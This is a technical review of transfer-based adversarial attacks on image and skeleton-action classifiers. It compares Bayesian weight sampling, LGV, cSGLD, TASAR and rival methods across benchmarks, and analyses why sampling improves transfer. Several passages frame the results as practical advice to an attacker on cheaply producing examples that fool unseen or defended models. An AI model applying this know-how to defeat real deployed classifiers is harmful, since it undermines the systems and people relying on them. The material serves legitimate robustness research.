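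Drawing fresh samples can also take a lot of compute for networks with batch normalisation. An attacker who processes 5,000 images in 50 batches and draws a new sample at each of 50 steps per batch needs 2,500 samples. Refreshing the batch-normalisation statistics for each sample on 10% of the training data would take the equivalent of 250 forward passes over the whole training set. With a pool of 50 samples shared across batches, it would take five.

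Drawing unlimited samples from a distribution also doesn't always improve on the weights used to fit it. In preliminary experiments for the thesis, Gubri fitted SWAG, a Gaussian, to the few dozen weights that LGV saves from training, and found that attacking the SWAG samples transferred worse than attacking the saved weights.

### What the same training can achieve without sampling

Before training or sampling more networks, an attacker can change the attack. Gubri and colleagues compared one ordinary ResNet-50 with a cSGLD surrogate, both trained for 135 epochs, and added momentum and random image resizing to each attack. The table gives averages over five targets, including another ResNet-50, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

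| Attack | One ordinary network | cSGLD |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| With random resizing and momentum | 60.9% | 82.1% |

With resizing and momentum, the ordinary network outperformed plain cSGLD on average and on four of the five targets. Both changes need almost no extra compute, so an attacker should try them before doing more training. Sampling still helped after these changes, with cSGLD adding 21 points to the improved attack, compared with 30 points to plain I-FGSM.

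In the 2025 RaPA experiments, the benefits of adding real networks and randomly changing one network also overlapped. Random pruning's lead over Clean Feature Mixup shrank from 12.8 points with one surrogate to 2.6 with five, probably because the extra architectures supplied much of the variety that pruning had provided. Pruning a single network was still far less effective than using five.

### When trained networks are free

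For common ImageNet architectures, the attacker rarely has to train an ensemble, because public libraries supply dozens of trained networks. Even the 15 ResNet-50s that count as 1,950 epochs in the T-DEE comparison were downloaded. Against a ResNet-50 target, they reach a 98.28% success rate with no training by the attacker, while cSGLD reaches 90.77% after 225 epochs. The compute ratio of 2.51 therefore doesn't matter to an attacker who can use the downloaded networks.

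Attack compute isn't a reason to prefer sampling either, because the one-sample loop computes the same number of gradients with 15 networks as with one. Storing 15 networks is also easy, since the weights of a ResNet-50 take up only about 100 megabytes.

Downloaded networks don't guarantee a strong ensemble, though. The attacker didn't have to train any of the four architectures in the test by Li and colleagues, but fine-tuning one ResNet-50 for ten epochs improved transfer far more than adding three more networks. An attacker with the training data can also fine-tune every downloaded network, using about as much compute as 20 epochs of training for each. Fine-tuning five networks would then take the compute of about 100 epochs, less than training one more from scratch.

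The compute argument for sampling weights is strongest where no suitable networks exist, such as for a specialised set of images that the attacker has collected or copied. The first network then needs a full training run with either method. Going by the ImageNet results, fine-tuning that network is a better next step than training a second one. Fine-tuning takes about a sixth of the compute, and it raised average success against seven other architectures by 33 points before SWAG, whereas a second independent ResNet-50 raised success against the same architecture by 16.5 points. These gains aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests with different perturbation budgets. An attacker without the training data can't fine-tune or run cSGLD, and can only use noise, random masks and downloadable networks.

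## Which targets do the gains reach, and do they hold in independent tests?

Weight sampling helps most against targets that resemble the surrogate. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the gains are largest against other convolutional networks, smaller against vision transformers and very small against networks with strong adversarial training. Other researchers have confirmed in their own tests that the Bayesian attack transfers better than a plain one. Whether it transfers better than competing methods depends on the targets and on the rest of the attack.

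### From convolutional networks to transformers

Li and colleagues' full method averaged 91.33% against other convolutional networks at a budget of 8/255. The table shows how the same ResNet-50 surrogate did against four vision transformers at the same budget. The last column comes from their later paper, which repeats the method on new test images.

| Target | I-FGSM | LGV | Full method | Full method, later paper |
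|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.70% | 11.18% | 21.66% | 24.04% |
| Swin-B | 5.18% | 12.14% | 21.84% | 24.84% |
| BEiT-B | 3.64% | 11.66% | 29.78% | 33.60% |
| DeiT-B | 5.92% | 20.02% | 43.53% | 17.88% |

The method multiplies I-FGSM's success by four to eight, but more than half of the examples still fail against each transformer. The largest gain, against DeiT-B, is also the least certain. In the later paper, success was 2 to 4 points higher against the other three transformers but 26 points lower against DeiT-B. LGV also did worse against DeiT-B there, at 12.64%, so the target model probably changed. Both papers use transformers from timm, a public library of trained networks with several versions of DeiT. Some of those versions were trained on the outputs of a convolutional network, which might make them easier to fool with examples made on a ResNet.

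In the later paper, the same method succeeded only about half the time against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, so the difference between convolution and attention does not fully explain the gap.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples. Li and colleagues attacked four networks trained this way, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and an ordinary ResNet-50 again as the surrogate.

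| Adversarially trained target | I-FGSM | ILA++ | LGV | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 9.48% | 30.90% | 39.06% | 67.05% |
| Inception v3 | 11.94% | 15.54% | 18.00% | 25.89% |
| DeiT-S | 10.68% | 11.08% | 11.50% | 12.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.26% | 10.08% | 10.56% | 11.02% |

The gain is 58 points on the EfficientNet and less than 2 on the ResNet-50, even though the surrogate is also a ResNet-50. How a target was trained can therefore affect the gain more than its architecture does.

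The kind of adversarial training probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues cite three training methods for the four targets but don't say which method was used for which target. One of them, AdvProp, was developed on EfficientNets to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It gives adversarial images their own batch-normalisation layers and discards those layers after training, so the finished network may not resist attacks. If the EfficientNet was trained this way, the 67.05% figure is weak evidence about robust targets.

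The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, in contrast, do resist attacks. In their later paper, Li and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S from the same source each kept an accuracy of about 35.5% under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks with full access to the network. They added a ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, which kept about 55%. These three were also harder to fool by transfer. Sampling weights alone gave success rates of about 17% against the first two targets and 7% against the other three. Adding input noise and the matching fine-tuning raised the rates to about 21% and 8%.

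Even these low rates may overstate the attack's success. The earlier paper used test images that the ordinary convolutional targets classify correctly. If an adversarially trained network misclassifies some of them without an attack, those errors count as successes. The choice of images clearly matters, because the same method's success rate against the ResNet-50 was 11.02% in one paper and 16.86% in the other, a larger difference than its gain over I-FGSM.

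On robust targets, as on ordinary ones, preparing the surrogate for changes in its input helps more than preparing it for changes in its weights. Raising the input penalty $\lambda_e$ from 0 to 10 with no weight penalty increased the average over the five robust targets from 10.86% to 22.72%, while raising the weight penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 with no input penalty increased it only to 11.48%. But the setting with the high input penalty and no weight penalty works poorly on ordinary targets, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended has to compromise.

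### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It guarantees that no change below a certain Euclidean length can alter the vote. Against a smoothed ResNet-50 at 16/255, Li and colleagues raised I-FGSM's success from 9.74% to 29.25%. LGV reached 17.64% and ILA++ 16.06%.

This result is consistent with the guarantee because it shows how the defence behaves far outside the guaranteed range. If every value of a 224-by-224 colour image changes by 16/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of 24.3, whereas guarantees for ImageNet networks usually cover a few units at most.

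In the later paper, adding input noise to the weight-sampling attack raised its success rate against a smoothed ResNet-50 from 26.76% to 85.04%. The same change had added only about 2 points on average against adversarially trained targets. The gain is plausibly larger on the smoothed model because the attack with input noise optimizes images to fool the surrogate even after random noise is added, and a smoothed target always adds random noise before it classifies.

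### Combining weight sampling with other attacks

Weight sampling changes the network, so it can be combined with attacks that transform the image or alter backpropagation, the calculation that carries gradients back through the network. Li and colleagues tried adding Admix, LinBP and ILA++ to weight sampling in tests on the ten convolutional targets. LinBP ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps when computing gradients. ILA++ starts from a finished adversarial example and strengthens its effect on the features in a middle layer.

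| Added method | Alone | With weight sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.33% |
| LinBP | 52.65% | 92.06% |
| Admix | 42.40% | 92.47% |
| ILA++ | 62.89% | 94.65% |

ILA++ removed 38% of the remaining failures. Most of its benefit came on the two hardest targets, where success rose from 73.12% to 87.65% against Inception v3 and from 77.60% to 84.44% against PNASNet. LinBP lowered success against ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101, WRN-101 and PNASNet by between 0.5 and 1.7 points, although Li and colleagues write that every combination improved transfer to every target.

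The later paper leaves more room for improvement because its targets include transformers. In its tests, ILA++ raised weight sampling's average success rate from 56.06% to 68.88%, nearly as much as random resizing did. Over the four transformers, ILA++ almost doubled the average, from 25.1% to 47.5%. Momentum, LinBP and SGM (which favours gradients that pass through skip connections) each added only 2.5 to 4 points.

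These additions helped little once the attack also sampled input noise. ILA++ raised the average from 75.20% to 77.47%, and momentum, LinBP and SGM each raised it by less than a percentage point. Much of the benefit of ILA++ and random resizing therefore seems to overlap with that of input noise.

### TA-Bench, a common protocol from the same authors

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with rivals on top of a basic attack such as I-FGSM. A method can look strong there because it adds something a better basic attack would already have. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark TA-Bench to check for this in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. The same four researchers wrote the first Bayesian attack paper, so TA-Bench is not an independent test.

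The evaluation covered more than 30 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps each. It also included a search for the best combination of simple changes to the attack. The best one found adds uniform noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image at random, and uses a form of momentum. It needs only one augmented image per step.

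Four of the methods (RFA, DRA, LGV and the Bayesian method) change how the surrogate is trained. RFA uses adversarial training, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients push an image away from the typical images of its class. The table gives average attack success against nine other networks with a ResNet-50 surrogate, calculated from the targets' accuracy on the adversarial examples.

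| Surrogate training | With I-FGSM | With the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.21% | 64.30% |
| LGV | 25.16% | 68.18% |
| Bayesian | 36.60% | 72.91% |
| DRA | 51.45% | 48.90% |
| RFA | 52.51% | 57.00% |

With I-FGSM, the Bayesian surrogate came third of the four, about 15 points behind DRA and RFA. With the stronger attack, it came first, and DRA and RFA fell below the ordinary network. The Bayesian surrogate's gain over the ordinary network shrank from 24.4 points to 8.6, so weight sampling still helps a well-designed attack, but only about a third as much as the usual comparison suggests.

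Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 separate images, using the same networks they later used as targets. They then attacked 15 more networks and report that their conclusions held. The ranking compares only success rates and doesn't adjust for the extra training each surrogate needs.

The benchmark does match computation for methods that average gradients over several noisy images. Simple baselines with the same kind of noise and the same number of gradients per step as three published attacks did better than all three. The same check would be useful for the Bayesian attack with input noise, which averages 25 gradients per step.

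### TransferAttack, a benchmark by other researchers

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks with their TransferAttack library. They list Li and colleagues' method as the More Bayesian Attack (MBA) and group it with ensemble-based attacks. Their settings differ from TA-Bench's. They use a budget of 16/255, ten steps, 1,000 images and, for most methods, momentum. The targets are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

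MBA had the best average of the eight ensemble attacks, at 74.1%. A plain ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 averaged 66.8%. These averages overstate how well the plain ensemble transfers, because its four surrogates are also the four convolutional targets. The table therefore excludes those four targets from everything but the overall average. Its first two columns are calculated from the results for individual targets. The table also includes two attacks from another of the benchmark's groups.

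| Attack | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 44.6% | 44.1% | 58.8% |
| Plain ensemble of four networks | 54.4% | 50.4% | 66.8% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 74.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| DRA | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |

Against the transformers, MBA was nearly 16 points ahead of the next-best ensemble attack, which is good independent evidence that MBA's gains are real. But DRA and Adversarial Weight Tuning, which each need only one ResNet-50, did even better. DRA beat MBA by 12 points overall and by about 26 points on the defences.

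It is unclear which networks MBA used. The benchmark says all eight ensemble attacks used the four convolutional networks together, but this can't be right for Ghost Networks, which succeeded 99.3% of the time against ResNet-50 and only 51.6% against Inception v3. That pattern fits a ResNet-50 surrogate alone. If MBA also used only a ResNet-50, its result is more impressive, because it beat ensembles with direct access to four of the targets. The attacks also differ in computation. Each takes ten steps, but an ensemble of four needs four gradients per step, and MBA and DRA also need fine-tuning.

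MBA's results against the defences varied widely. It reached 90.8% against HGD, which cleans the image with a trained denoiser before classifying it, compared with 63.0% for the plain ensemble. It reached 82.3% against NRP, which also cleans the image, below the ensemble's 93.8%. It reached only 24.8% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model.

The figures for adversarial training and smoothing look higher than those of Li and colleagues partly because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the target gets wrong without an attack. Plain I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained target, and no attack in the benchmark's main untargeted tables scored much lower. Most of MBA's 48.6% against that target therefore probably comes from such images. The same applies to the smoothed target, where I-FGSM scored 26.2% and MBA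 36.7%.

DRA has outperformed the Bayesian method in three comparisons that use a basic attack. In the later paper by Li and colleagues, DRA averaged 62.03% against ordinary targets and 17.68% against adversarially trained ones, while weight sampling averaged 56.06% and 11.12%. Only their extended method, which uses input noise and a larger input penalty, beat DRA on both types of target. Plain weight sampling came out ahead only with the stronger attack in TA-Bench. Wang and colleagues' benchmark does not cover combinations of attacks from different groups.

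### Targeted attacks and transformer surrogates

The main Bayesian experiments on images are all untargeted. For targeted attacks, the evidence on changing the surrogate's weights comes mainly from random masks. RaPA's pruning raised targeted success, but Ghost Networks lowered it. Gaussian samples help in untargeted attacks, but they may not help in targeted ones.

There is also little evidence on transformer surrogates, although they may be the better choice for an attacker. When Li and colleagues ran SGM with the stronger attack in TA-Bench, examples made on ViT-B fooled the five convolutional targets 63% to 72% of the time, while examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the four transformers 52% to 63% of the time. An attack that makes extra classifiers out of the intermediate layers of DeiT-B averaged 81.39%, compared with 72.91% for the Bayesian ResNet-50. That gap is large, although the targets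 differ slightly because each surrogate attacks the nine other networks.

TA-Bench used only ResNet-50 for the four surrogate-training methods and left newer architectures to future work. Fine-tuning a transformer for weight noise and sampling weights around it would show whether the two advantages combine.

### TASAR: sampling only a small part of the network

*TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian approach from image classifiers to networks that recognise human actions, such as throwing or walking, from sequences of body-joint positions. Ordinary attacks transfer poorly between these networks. Diao and colleagues find that these networks' loss rises more sharply than an image classifier's when the weights change, and they try to smooth it.

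Instead of fine-tuning the whole surrogate, they freeze it and attach a small two-layer network to its output. If $f(x)$ is the frozen network's list of class scores and $g$ is the attached network, the new scores are

$$f(x)+g\big(f(x)\big).$$

The attack uses three versions of $g$ and adds Gaussian noise to the weights of each one 20 times, for 60 weight samples per step. Diao and colleagues train $g$ with the worst-case objective of Li and colleagues, so that its loss stays low when its weights change.

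This needs far less computation than sampling the whole network, but it also limits how much the samples can differ. Because $g$ sees only the class scores, the input gradient for any sample has the form

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_c a_c\,\nabla_x f_c(x),$$

where $f_c$ is the frozen network's score for class $c$. Changing $g$ changes the numbers $a_c$ but not the gradients they multiply. All 60 samples therefore rely on the same internal features, and one backward pass through the frozen network is enough for all of them. Gaussian noise on every weight would change the features too.

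TASAR also accounts for motion. In a recording, each frame depends on the one before, so a change to one frame should carry over to the next. Diao and colleagues fit a simple linear model in which frame $t$ is a matrix $A_t$ times frame $t-1$, plus a constant and noise. The gradient for frame $t-1$ then gains a term from the following frame:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}A_t.$$

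A second model does the same with two earlier frames, and the attack uses a weighted average of the ordinary gradient and these two.

### How well TASAR transfers

Diao and colleagues tested four surrogates on each of two large datasets, NTU60 and NTU120. TASAR averaged 35.5% against unseen targets, compared with 19.3% for I-FGSM and 27.4% for MIG, the next-best method on average. It had the highest average in seven of the eight combinations of surrogate and dataset. With a transformer as the surrogate on NTU60, TASAR averaged 32.7%, compared with 15.7% for I-FGSM. This is some evidence that the approach can work on a transformer, although the transformer's own weights stayed fixed.

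As with images, the gains depended heavily on the target. On NTU60, with the graph network ST-GCN as the surrogate, the attack success rate rose from 8.33% to 64.60% against MS-G3D, another graph network, but only from 15.44% to 17.22% against SkateFormer, a transformer.

TASAR improved targeted attacks, but their success rates remained low. Its average success on unseen targets was between 6.8% and 9.3%, depending on the surrogate, compared with 1.7% to 3.4% for I-FGSM with momentum. Nearly all of TASAR's targeted rates match a whole number of successes out of 132, so each was probably measured on about 132 recordings. If so, each rate has a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points.

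In an experiment that varied the number of samples, little of the gain depended on sampling. The table gives the average for ST-GCN on NTU60 against four other graph networks, calculated from the individual results.

| Versions of the attached network | No weight noise | 10 noise draws each | 20 noise draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 41.7% | 41.6% |

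I-FGSM averaged 12.7% against the same targets. A single attached network with no noise reached 40.2%, and using 60 samples added only 4 points. Using more versions without noise made the results slightly worse. Most of the improvement therefore comes from attaching and training the extra layers, or from the motion gradient. The motion gradient's share is uncertain because Diao and colleagues say they left it out of this experiment, but the result for three versions and 20 draws is identical to the full method's in their main table.

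Diao and colleagues also compared TASAR with the earlier Bayesian attack by Li and colleagues, using MS-G3D as the surrogate for both. TASAR transferred best and the earlier attack came second, ahead of two ensemble attacks that used three surrogates. Diao and colleagues count 12.78 million parameters for MS-G3D alone, about 0.012 million more for TASAR, and 255.57 million for the earlier attack, which equals 20 complete copies of the network. An attacker could avoid most of that storage by keeping only the mean and variance of each weight and drawing samples when needed.

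Diao and colleagues then attacked two kinds of defended networks. BEAT adds a Bayesian component to a trained classifier, while TRADES is a form of adversarial training. Across surrogate-target pairs with different architectures, average success against BEAT was 24.7% for I-FGSM with momentum and 45.3% for TASAR. Against TRADES, the gain was smaller, from 7.9% to 11.5%, and on NTU60 the momentum attack did better than TASAR in one of the four pairings.

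## Why would weights near one network help against another network?

A network trained from a different random start has weights far from the surrogate's, so it isn't obvious why small changes to the surrogate's weights should help attack it. Gubri and colleagues have offered two explanations. The Bayesian explanation is that weight samples represent the networks that the target might be. The second, from *LGV*, is that averaging or varying the weights makes the surrogate's loss flatter, so an adversarial example still works if the target's loss surface is slightly shifted.

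For samples near one network, flatness explains more of the results than the Bayesian argument does, though not all of them. The Bayesian argument works better for samples from several solutions, but only if it is about the functions the networks compute rather than their weights.

### The posterior argument

The Bayesian attack minimises the posterior predictive probability of the true label, which is the label's probability averaged over the weight posterior. The attack makes sense only if ordinary training produces weights that roughly follow that posterior. Gubri and colleagues base this assumption on two earlier results about SGD. Mandt and colleagues (2017) showed that SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving around an optimum, and that the distribution of its weights approximates a posterior. Mingard and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between how likely SGD is to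 reach a function and that function's posterior probability. Gubri and colleagues combine the two results by averaging over optima.

The first result doesn't quite fit ordinary training, which lowers the learning rate over time. The ResNet-50s used as ImageNet surrogates started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten every 30 epochs, so it was 0.00001 by the end of the 130 epochs. The variance of SGD's weights around an optimum is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so it should shrink about 10,000-fold, except in directions so flat that the weights have no time to settle. A target trained this way would lie near the bottom of its own low-loss region. Possible targets would then differ mainly in which region they reached, and noise around one solution doesn't reproduce that difference.

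The posterior also depends on the prior, which the attacker infers from the strength of weight decay. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and 1.28 million training images, the implied Gaussian has a variance of $1/(N\lambda)=1/128$ and a standard deviation of 0.088, about 18 times the noise level of 0.005 that worked for ResNet-50. The prior alone therefore does not justify staying so close to the trained weights.

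If the architecture is unknown, Gubri and colleagues weight each candidate architecture $a$ by $p(a\mid D)\propto p(D\mid a)\,p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the attacker's prior and the evidence $p(D\mid a)$ measures how well the architecture explains the training labels. On a large dataset, the evidence would overwhelm the prior. If one architecture gave each label a log-probability 0.01 higher on average than another did, the total difference over ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels would be 12,800, making that architecture $e^{12{,}800}$ times as probable as the other. The attacker would then use just one architecture, although experiments show that using several helps.

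Gubri and colleagues avoid this by assuming equal evidence for all architectures. A better justification for equal weights may be that the evidence measures how well each architecture explains the labels, whereas the attacker wants to know which one the target's owner chose.

### Nearby weights are not plausible targets

A narrow Gaussian around one network is clearly wrong as a guess about the target's weights. At $\sigma=0.005$, the noisy copies of a ResNet-50 all lie about 25.3 from the original. Two unrelated sets of weights with a standard deviation of 0.021, a typical starting value for one of its wide layers, would be about 150 apart. The distance between trained networks will differ from this estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact distance, because the Gaussian's density at only twice the noise radius is about $e^{38{,}000{,}000}$ times lower than at the radius.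 If the target has another architecture, the distance isn't defined, because the two networks' weights belong to different spaces.

However, the weights affect the attack only through the probabilities that the network assigns to images near $x$. Two networks that compute the same function are therefore interchangeable, however far apart their weights are. For example, reordering the 512 channels of a hidden layer along with their connections gives $512!$ equivalent sets of weights (more than $10^{1{,}166}$), and the attacker needs only one of them.

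The finding by Mingard and colleagues is also about functions. Thinking in terms of functions allows comparisons between architectures, since every classifier maps images to label probabilities. The samples' usefulness then depends on whether their functions vary in the same ways as those of independently trained networks.

cSGLD gives some evidence that they do. The table compares one ResNet-50 with cSGLD samples of a ResNet-50, both trained for 135 epochs, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

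| Target | One network | cSGLD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.81% | 78.71% | 30.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.29% | 65.11% | 32.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.43% | 61.49% | 38.1 |
| MNASNet | 22.52% | 51.81% | 29.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.77% | 31.11% | 18.3 |

Gubri and colleagues conclude that some of the directions that fool the sampled networks also fool other architectures. The samples improve transfer more against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 than against another ResNet-50, where the gain would be largest if the samples helped by resembling the target's weights.

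The case is weaker for Gaussian noise around one network. The noise's first-order effects on the gradient cancel on average, so averaging many noisy copies cannot remove the original network's peculiarities without the effects of curvature, which are central to the flatness explanation.

### How much the random start matters

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much transfer depends on the initial weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 VGG-19 targets that differed only in their initial weights, and attacked them with 10,000 adversarial examples made on another VGG-19. The average success rate was 36%.

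For each example, they computed the share of targets it fooled, which is close to what the Bayesian attack tries to maximise. This share had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45 across examples. A yes-or-no outcome with that mean has a total variance of $0.36\times0.64=0.230$, and $0.45^2=0.203$ of that is variation between examples, so only about an eighth came from the choice of target. Many examples must therefore have fooled nearly all of the retrained networks or nearly none. In a similar test on MNIST handwritten digits, the mean was 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.18, so a little over half of the variance came from the choice of target.

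The surrogate's random initialization also mattered. When Katzir and Elovici repeated the attack from a second VGG-19 that differed only in its initial weights, about 20% of the outcomes changed. Excluding examples that fooled no target lowered agreement between the two surrogates to 27%, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement because the exclusion removes many cases in which both surrogates failed.

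These results give attackers a reason to average over surrogates. Katzir and Elovici instead emphasise that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular example will work. However, they did not test weight samples, and their attack stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so its examples are probably more fragile than those from I-FGSM.

### The objection that gradients cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, under certain conditions, the input gradient averaged over the posterior is exactly zero. An attack that followed this average would have no direction to move in.

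The proof assumes a very large network, unlimited training data and images that lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. A fully trained network then has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss gradient along the surface is zero. The gradient perpendicular to the surface can still be large, because no training images lie off the surface to constrain it. For any network with perpendicular gradient $v$, Carbone and colleagues construct another that agrees with it on the surface but has perpendicular gradient $-v$. An uninformative prior gives both networks the same posterior probability, so their gradients cancel when averaged.

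*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the result to infinitely wide networks, where the average gradient vanishes even if every sampled network is individually vulnerable.

A two-pixel example shows how cancellation would affect an attack. Suppose real images always have $x_2=0$, and two equally likely networks give the true label scores of $1+2x_2$ and $1-2x_2$. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, their gradients with respect to $x_2$ at a real image are −0.54 and +0.54, which average to zero. But the average loss rises from 0.31 at $x_2=0$ to 0.68 at $x_2=1$, where one network gives the wrong label, although no change to $x_2$ fools both. The real image is a minimum of the average loss, so an attack that starts slightly away from it can still increase that loss.

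In this limit, transfer along those directions would depend largely on chance, since the target's gradient would be as likely to point one way as the other. In real networks, though, the gradients must share a component that survives averaging, because attacks succeeded more often when Gubri and colleagues averaged gradients from more networks. A single FGSM step using independently trained ResNet-50s succeeded against another ResNet-50 44.55% of the time with one network, 65.53% with five and 76.57% with 15.

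Carbone and colleagues support the theorem with experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Individual samples had gradients far from zero, but the average gradient shrank as they added samples. Since averaging vectors that point in different directions always shrinks them, the important question is how much of the gradient remains.

Gubri and colleagues reply that most gradients that vanish do so before any averaging. They count a gradient as vanished if its length is below $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-10, 59.15% of gradients from ordinary networks had vanished, compared with 3.04% of those from individual cSGLD samples. After averaging 15 networks, the shares were 63.96% and 2.52%. The exception was variational inference on MNIST, where averaging raised the share from 60.61% to 82.00% with the smallest network.

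So cancellation doesn't explain most of the vanished gradients, but the test can easily miss it. Averaging 15 equally long gradients that point in random directions leaves a vector about a quarter as long, which is still far above $10^{-8}$. Comparing the averaged gradient's length with those of the individual gradients would be a better test.

Overconfidence is a more likely cause of the vanishing gradients. The loss gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label, so the gradient is close to zero when $p$ is near 1. Gubri and colleagues credit cSGLD's fast convergence and restarts with avoiding this problem.

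### Why some of cSGLD's gains are too large

Vanishing gradients weaken ordinary surrogates mainly when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If the budget instead caps the change to each pixel, even a tiny gradient produces a full step. Under a Euclidean limit, the attack divides the gradient by its length, with a numerical tolerance to avoid dividing by zero, so a gradient shorter than the tolerance probably moves the image very little.

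The table gives I-FGSM results from Gubri and colleagues for surrogates and targets of the same architecture.

| Dataset | Vanished gradients, ordinary network | Limit on the change | One ordinary network | cSGLD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.60% | Per pixel | 34.53% | 41.49% | 7.0 |
| MNIST | 90.60% | Euclidean | 17.17% | 97.65% | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.15% | Per pixel | 77.59% | 92.74% | 15.2 |
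| CIFAR-10 | 59.15% | Euclidean | 43.17% | 92.38% | 49.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.11% | Per pixel | 57.79% | 90.77% | 33.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.11% | Euclidean | 64.95% | 94.41% | 29.5 |

The gain is several times larger under the Euclidean limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where many gradients vanish, but similar under both limits on ImageNet, where almost none do. The results with momentum, which rescales each gradient before adding it to the running total, also fit this explanation. Momentum raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's success under the Euclidean limit from 43.17% to 72.34%, reducing cSGLD's lead from 49 points to 20.

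The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 83.2 points, comes from a pair of MNIST networks under a Euclidean limit. Under a per-pixel limit, the gain for the same pair was 19.9 points. The ImageNet results and those with a per-pixel limit are therefore a better guide to how much sampling itself helps.

### Flatness and misalignment

In these experiments, LGV trained a finished network for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate, half the initial rate of ordinary training, and saved 40 sets of weights. To explain why attacks on these weights transfer, Gubri and colleagues propose that the target's loss surface around an image resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced. An adversarial example at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could then miss the target's peak, while one at a broad peak would still have a high loss on the target.

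In one dimension, suppose the surrogate's loss near its peak is $L_{\max}-\frac{h}{2}(\delta-\delta^*)^2$, and the target's loss is the same curve shifted by $s$. An example at $\delta^*$ then has a loss of

$$L_{\max}-\frac{hs^2}{2}$$

on the target. With $L_{\max}=5$ and $s=0.5$, the loss is 0 for a narrow peak with $h=40$ and 4.5 for a broad one with $h=4$. A lower peak can therefore transfer better if it is broader.

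This explanation partly overlaps with the Bayesian one. If the shift is random, choosing a broad peak maximises the average loss over a set of possible targets, each a shifted copy of the surrogate's function. The Bayesian explanation assumes a different set of plausible targets.

Gubri and colleagues first checked whether LGV makes the loss flatter in weight space. The table shows the curvature in the steepest direction, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the rise in loss when the weights move a distance of 100 in a random direction.

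| Weights | Steepest curvature | Total curvature | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| One saved network | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
| Mean of the saved weights | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

The second and third columns are consistent for the mean. Averaged over 25.6 million weights, its total curvature of 1,837 predicts a rise in loss of $\tfrac12\times100^2\times1{,}837/25{,}557{,}032=0.36$, close to the measured 0.40. For the original network, the same formula predicts 3.2, about half the actual rise, so its loss climbs faster than its local curvature suggests.

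They also plotted the loss in a plane through the clean image and two adversarial examples, averaged over 500 images. The original network's loss had a tall, narrow peak, while LGV's peak was much broader. The loss of a separately trained ResNet-50 looked like a shifted version of LGV's. This fits the hypothesis, but a plane covers only two of 150,528 dimensions, so it cannot show how large the overall displacement is.

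But flatness alone doesn't ensure good transfer. Each saved network lies in a flatter region than the original network, yet the original usually transfers better than any one of them. Lower accuracy may be part of the reason, since the original is 76.14% accurate and the saved networks are only 70.83% accurate even as a group. The mean of their weights is 72.17% accurate. Gubri and colleagues also tested points on the line between the mean and the original. Although the mean lay in a flat region, the best surrogates against ResNet-type targets were 15% to 54% of the way from the mean to the original.

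### What the centre, the noise and the saved weights contribute

LGV changes both the centre of the surrogate ensemble and the weights around it. To separate these effects, Gubri and colleagues attacked the mean of the saved weights alone, then the mean with isotropic Gaussian noise, then the saved weights. The table gives I-FGSM results at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 target | VGG-19 target | Inception v3 target |
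|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Mean of the saved weights | 84.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean plus random noise | 90.2% | 47.4% | 13.5% |
| Saved weights | 95.4% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

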